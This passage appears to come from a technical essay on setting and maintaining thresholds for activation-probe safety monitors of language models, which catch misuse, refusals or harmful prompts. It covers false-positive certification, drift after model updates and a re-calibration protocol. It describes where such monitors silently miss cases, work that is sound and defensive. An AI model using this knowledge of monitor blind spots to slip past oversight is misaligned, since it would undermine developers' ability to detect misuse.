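Gao uses a stricter rule, which picks the lowest threshold that keeps the true rate within the target with 95% confidence. This needs independent cases from the same distribution as the new ones, a stronger condition than exchangeability. It also needs a minimum number of them. If the true false-positive rate at some threshold were α, then m harmless cases would all fall below it with probability (1 − α)^m. Even the highest stored score can serve as a certified threshold only if

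(1 − α)^m ≤ 0.05

This requires 59 harmless cases for a 5% target and 299 for a 1% target. One of Gao's tests, on an agent using business software, had only 23 independent harmless cases, so the procedure set no threshold. The detector raised no false alarms because, without a threshold, it could not raise any alarms.

Certifying the threshold also lowers the true-positive rate. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a 1% target, the stricter rule sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth. The expected false-positive rate falls to about 0.5%, and on model A the true-positive rate falls from 75% to 66%. Using more harmless prompts makes this loss smaller, because the certified threshold then moves closer to the ordinary one.

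Alpman and Altun's data show why having few prompts is a problem. With 125 harmless prompts and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the exact quantile rule must set the threshold at the highest score. Their transferred mean-shift probes then caught a median of 48% of unsafe prompts. With an ordinary percentile, which allows a threshold slightly below the highest score, the probes caught 70%. But the typical false-positive rate was then 1.3%, and in one split out of 20 it was about 4.5% or higher.

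### Equal false alarms, unequal detection

The rule uses only harmless prompts, so it has no control over how many real cases score above the threshold. If both classes have normally distributed scores, the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate is

Φ((μ₁ − μ₀ − 2.326·σ₀) / σ₁)

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and spread of the harmless scores, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those of the real cases. The quantile rule finds the right value of μ₀ + 2.326·σ₀ for each model. The other two quantities, μ₁ and σ₁, remain whatever the model and probe make them. That is why models A and D, with the same AUROC and the same 1% false-positive rate, have true-positive rates of 75% and 48%.

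Alpman and Altun's XSTest results show the same thing with real probes. When the threshold is set using matching harmless prompts, every method in the table has a false-positive rate of about 5%.

| Probe | Unsafe prompts caught (median) |
|---|---|
| Mean-shift, refitted | 86% |
| Mean-shift, transferred by rotation | 81% |
| Logistic, refitted | 81% |
| Logistic, transferred by rotation | 51% |
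| Mean-shift on angles to anchors at all layers, transferred | 41% |
| Similarities to anchors at one layer, transferred | 18% |
| Logistic on angles to anchors at all layers, transferred | 6% |

Detection ranges from 81% to 6% among the transferred probes, and it also varies between pairs of models. For the middle half of the 30 pairs, the rotated mean-shift probes caught between 78% and 85% of unsafe prompts, while the rotated logistic probes caught between 29% and 63%. Both methods had nearly the same false-positive rate on every pair, so a developer who checked only false alarms would have found the detectors consistent across models and overlooked the wide variation in the logistic probes' misses.

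The same comparison works for detectors that don't read activations. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a small recurrent probe that Reflection AI built for its Beam model. They compared it with a monitor in which Kimi K3 reads the text, setting each detector's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless agent transcripts in a validation set. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test transcripts, and the text monitor caught 72.7%. Using the same false-positive limit makes the figures comparable, even though one detector scores activations and the other outputs a language model's judgements.

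### An AUROC of 0.957 and 64% detection

Gao gives an example of how poorly AUROC indicates a detector's performance in use. A monitor that combined an activation probe with features of the text had an AUROC of 0.957 for recognising high-stakes messages. At a threshold certified for 5% false alarms, it caught 64% of the high-stakes messages. The activation probe alone had an AUROC of 0.945 and caught 50%.

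The small number of calibration cases explains part of the shortfall. Gao had only 69 harmless cases, just above the minimum of 59, so the threshold had to be the highest score among them. The combined monitor's actual false-positive rate on the test was 0.7%, which left most of the 5% allowance unused. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, a monitor with this AUROC would catch 48% of cases at a 0.7% false-positive rate and 78% at 5%. The monitor caught more than the 48% predicted at its actual rate. With several hundred more harmless cases, Gao could probably have certified a lower threshold and caught more.

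More calibration data won't always be enough. In a second test, the monitors predicted whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request, and Gao had 372 harmless cases to set the threshold. At the threshold certified for a 5% false-positive rate, the combined monitor, with an AUROC of 0.935, caught 72% of refusals, below the 80% Gao had required. Its actual false-positive rate was 2.4%. The main limit was the overlap between the two classes at high scores, which a larger calibration set can't remove.

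Choosing between probes by AUROC can even favour the worse one. Gao trained one version of the refusal probe to rank cases well only where false-positive rates were below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold certified for a 10% false-positive rate, it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory, and a similar attempt for a 5% threshold lowered detection from 72% to 57%. It is better to compare probes at the false-positive rate one intends to use.

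### A check that needs no new labels

The guarantee no longer holds after the model is updated, because the stored scores come from the old model and the new scores come from the updated one. The developer can still run the stored harmless prompts through the updated model. Shire and Kim tested several ways of using the results to decide whether an old threshold has failed.

Their main check uses only the mean and spread of the harmless scores, μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. (The subscript 1 now refers to the updated model, not to real cases.) It treats both sets of scores as normal and compares the shares above the old threshold T:

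G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀) / σ₀)]

If G is 1, the estimated false-positive rate has not changed. The check raises a warning if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5, meaning that the rate seems to have at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

Suppose the harmless scores have a mean of −4 and a spread of 1.5 before the update, and the threshold is −0.4. The threshold is 2.4 spreads above the mean, and 0.82% of the area under a normal curve lies beyond that point. After the update, the mean is −3.6 and the spread is 1.6, so the same threshold is only 2.0 spreads above the mean, with 2.28% of the area beyond it. G is 2.28/0.82, or 2.8, so the check raises a warning.

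The normal curve doesn't have to match the real scores exactly. In this example it gives 0.82% before the update, although the developer may have set the threshold so that exactly 1% of real scores exceeded it. Taking a ratio cancels some of this error if the distribution keeps roughly the same shape.

Shire and Kim tested the check on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. They set the threshold and calculated the means and spreads on one group of harmless prompts, then measured the false-positive rate on another. They call a combination damaged if its false-positive rate rose or fell by at least a factor of two. On average, about 103 of the combinations were damaged.

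| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-curve estimate, G | 92% | 90% |
| Counting stored prompts at or above the threshold | 94% | 89% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores | 97% | 54% |
| Rule based on AUROC | 2% | 100% |

The AUROC rule, based on Duan's criteria, raises a warning when AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. It missed nearly all of the damage because the updates moved harmless and harmful scores together. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether two sets of scores have the same distribution. It caught the most damage, but it also raised warnings for nearly half of the undamaged combinations because it detects changes in low scores, which have no effect on alarms.

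Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the formula and is easier to explain. But the count is noisy, because only about 10 of 1,000 prompts start out above a 1% threshold. The formula uses all 1,000 scores but depends on the shape of their distribution. A developer can easily use both methods.

The formula did worse on some models than it did overall. On Qwen2.5, where few layers were damaged, it caught only about one damaged layer in three. On the update from the Llama 3 base model to the Llama 3.1 base model, it flagged two of the three undamaged layers. These groups of layers are tiny and the layers in each share the same weights, so the results don't show that the check suits some families better than others. Still, the 92% average over layers doesn't guarantee a similar result on the next update.

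False positives can also become more common on one kind of input while the overall rate stays the same. When Shire and Kim moved a probe from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate on ordinary test prompts rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged XSTest's safe prompts 2.2 times as often. The stored prompts should therefore include harmless inputs that resemble the ones the probe is meant to catch, and false positives should be counted separately for each kind of input.

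### Setting the threshold again

If the old threshold has failed, the developer can apply the quantile rule to the new scores of the same stored prompts, without changing the probe's weights. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts in nine combinations of update and dataset. The average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its 1% target. Using new harmless prompts from the same source gave 0.96 to 1.02 times the target. For a small neural-network probe, the same repair kept the rate within a factor of two of the target in all nine combinations.

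The new threshold didn't always restore detection. After the update that turned Mistral-7B v0.1 into an assistant, detection of harmful prompts with the new threshold was 35% on Aegis, down from 40%, and 63% on WildGuardMix, down from 71%. In the other seven combinations, it was close to its old level or higher. Although the detectors had equal false-positive rates, detection across all nine combinations ranged from 35% to 72%, largely because the two datasets differ in difficulty.

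To reuse the reference prompts on a new model, developers must keep the text of the prompts, because the old model's scores are useless on the new one. They must also protect the prompts from tampering.

A developer who hasn't kept harmless prompts might use unlabelled traffic instead. One way is to measure the share of traffic that scored above the old threshold and set the new threshold to flag the same share. In Shire and Kim's tests, this gave a false-positive rate of 0.98 to 1.09 times the target when harmful prompts stayed at 1% of traffic. When they rose to 5%, the false-positive rate on Aegis fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times the target, and detection fell to between 21% and 23%.

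On Model A, for example, the detector flags 1.74% of all traffic when 1% of traffic is misuse. If misuse rises to 5% and the developer keeps flagging 1.74% of traffic, the threshold has to rise to about 3.4, and the share of misuse the detector catches falls from 75% to 34%.

A few real cases among the supposedly harmless prompts have a similar effect. If 1% of the stored prompts on model A are unnoticed real cases, most of them score near the top and raise the threshold to about 2.67, and detection falls to 63%. Someone should read the highest-scoring stored prompts before relying on the threshold, but they shouldn't remove prompts merely for scoring high, since that would discard the false alarms the threshold is meant to limit.

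Another repair is to standardise the activations again, using each one's mean and spread on the new model, but Shire and Kim found that this works only if the reference prompts have the same mix of harmful and harmless cases as the probe's training data. The false-positive rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times the target with balanced data, but with traffic that was 99% harmless it was 4.7 to 9.8 times the target on Aegis and more than 20 times on WildGuardMix. Because the probes were trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, their zero point lies between the two classes. Centring mostly harmless traffic on that point moves ordinary prompts much closer to the harmful side.

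### What realignment repairs

Realignment is meant to convert the updated model's activations back into their old form before they reach the old probe. It uses the same kinds of map as transfer between models, fitted on unlabelled texts.

Duan seems to disagree with Shire and Kim about whether realignment works. Duan examined 216 combinations of monitor, update and other settings, and realignment repaired all 111 that needed it without using any labels. Shire and Kim tested realignment on 27 combinations and fine-tuning runs. The false-positive rate at the old threshold was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 with a ridge-regression map, and in 13 with a rotation.

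The two studies measured different things. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUROC or ended with an AUROC above 0.70, and neither condition involves a threshold. Realignment also preserved AUROC by a similar standard in all of Shire and Kim's cases, so the two studies agree on ranking.

On model A, a realigned probe could meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose that realignment restores the ranking perfectly but shrinks every score to 80% of its original value. The AUROC is again 0.983, but at the old threshold of 2.326, the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.18% and detection falls from 75% to 54%. Ridge regression does shrink activations in some directions, but Shire and Kim haven't established that this is why their false-positive rates were off.

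The studies' probes had also degraded in different ways. Duan's 111 probes had lost a substantial part of their ranking ability, which realignment could restore. For example, the AUROC of the personal-information monitors fell by 0.13 to 0.15 from an original 0.855, and realignment brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861. None of Shire and Kim's frozen probes had lost enough AUROC to count as needing repair. Their scores were in the wrong place relative to the threshold, and setting a new threshold fixes that more directly than realignment does.

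Duan's standard is lenient in theory, because a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would catch only about 6% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate if scores were normally distributed with equal spread. But the results Duan reports in detail are much better. Harmful-request monitors also regained almost all of their lost AUROC, and control maps fitted on mismatched pairs of texts made the probes worse. Realignment therefore seems to repair the ranking in the models tested, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B.

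If a frozen probe ranks cases badly after an update, the developer can first realign the activations and then apply the quantile rule to the realigned scores of harmless prompts. The quantile rule restores the false-positive rate even if realignment has changed the scale of the scores. If the frozen probe still ranks cases well, realignment brings little benefit and adds a map that the developer has to maintain.

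### A protocol for a new model

The steps below apply to both updated models and models from another family. "Labelled cases" are confirmed examples of the behaviour that the detector should catch. Someone also has to confirm that the harmless prompts are harmless, but these are usually much easier to find.

| Step | Labelled cases needed? |
|---|---|
| 1. Decide what counts as one case (a message, a conversation or a whole task) and choose the false-positive target. | No |
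| 2. Collect several thousand harmless cases from the traffic the detector will monitor, including ones that resemble real cases. Split them at random into a set for choosing the threshold and a set for checking it. | No |
| 3. Refit the probe on the new model. If that isn't possible, transfer the old probe, or keep it if the model is only an update. | Yes to refit; no to transfer or keep |
| 4. Run the first harmless set through the new model in its own chat format, and set the threshold with the quantile rule. | No |
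| 5. Count false alarms on the second harmless set, overall and for each kind of input. | No |
| 6. Measure the true-positive rate at that threshold for each kind of real case. | Yes |
| 7. If people will act on the detector's stated probabilities, correct them with Platt scaling and check them at the rate of real cases expected in use. | Yes |
| 8. After every update, run the stored harmless cases again. Count those above the threshold, calculate G, and set a new threshold if the rate has moved. | No |
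| 9. Measure the true-positive rate again after the update. | Yes |

A developer without labelled cases can complete steps 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8, which is enough to give every model nearly the same false-positive rate. Steps 6 and 9 are needed to find out how much each detector misses. For a behaviour such as lying or sycophancy, the labelled cases in those two steps have to come from the new model's own responses.

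The fewer labelled cases the developer has, the larger a difference between models must be for them to detect it. If a detector catches 75% of 100 independent real cases, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. With 1,000 cases, it is less than 3 points. With only a handful, the developer can identify a detector that misses nearly everything, but can't tell whether a detector works better on Llama or on Qwen.

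If step 6 shows that a detector misses too many cases, lowering the threshold will catch more of them but push the false-positive rate above its target. To catch more cases without exceeding the target, the developer needs a better probe, perhaps one trained on more varied texts or reading a different layer, and then has to repeat the procedure from step 4.
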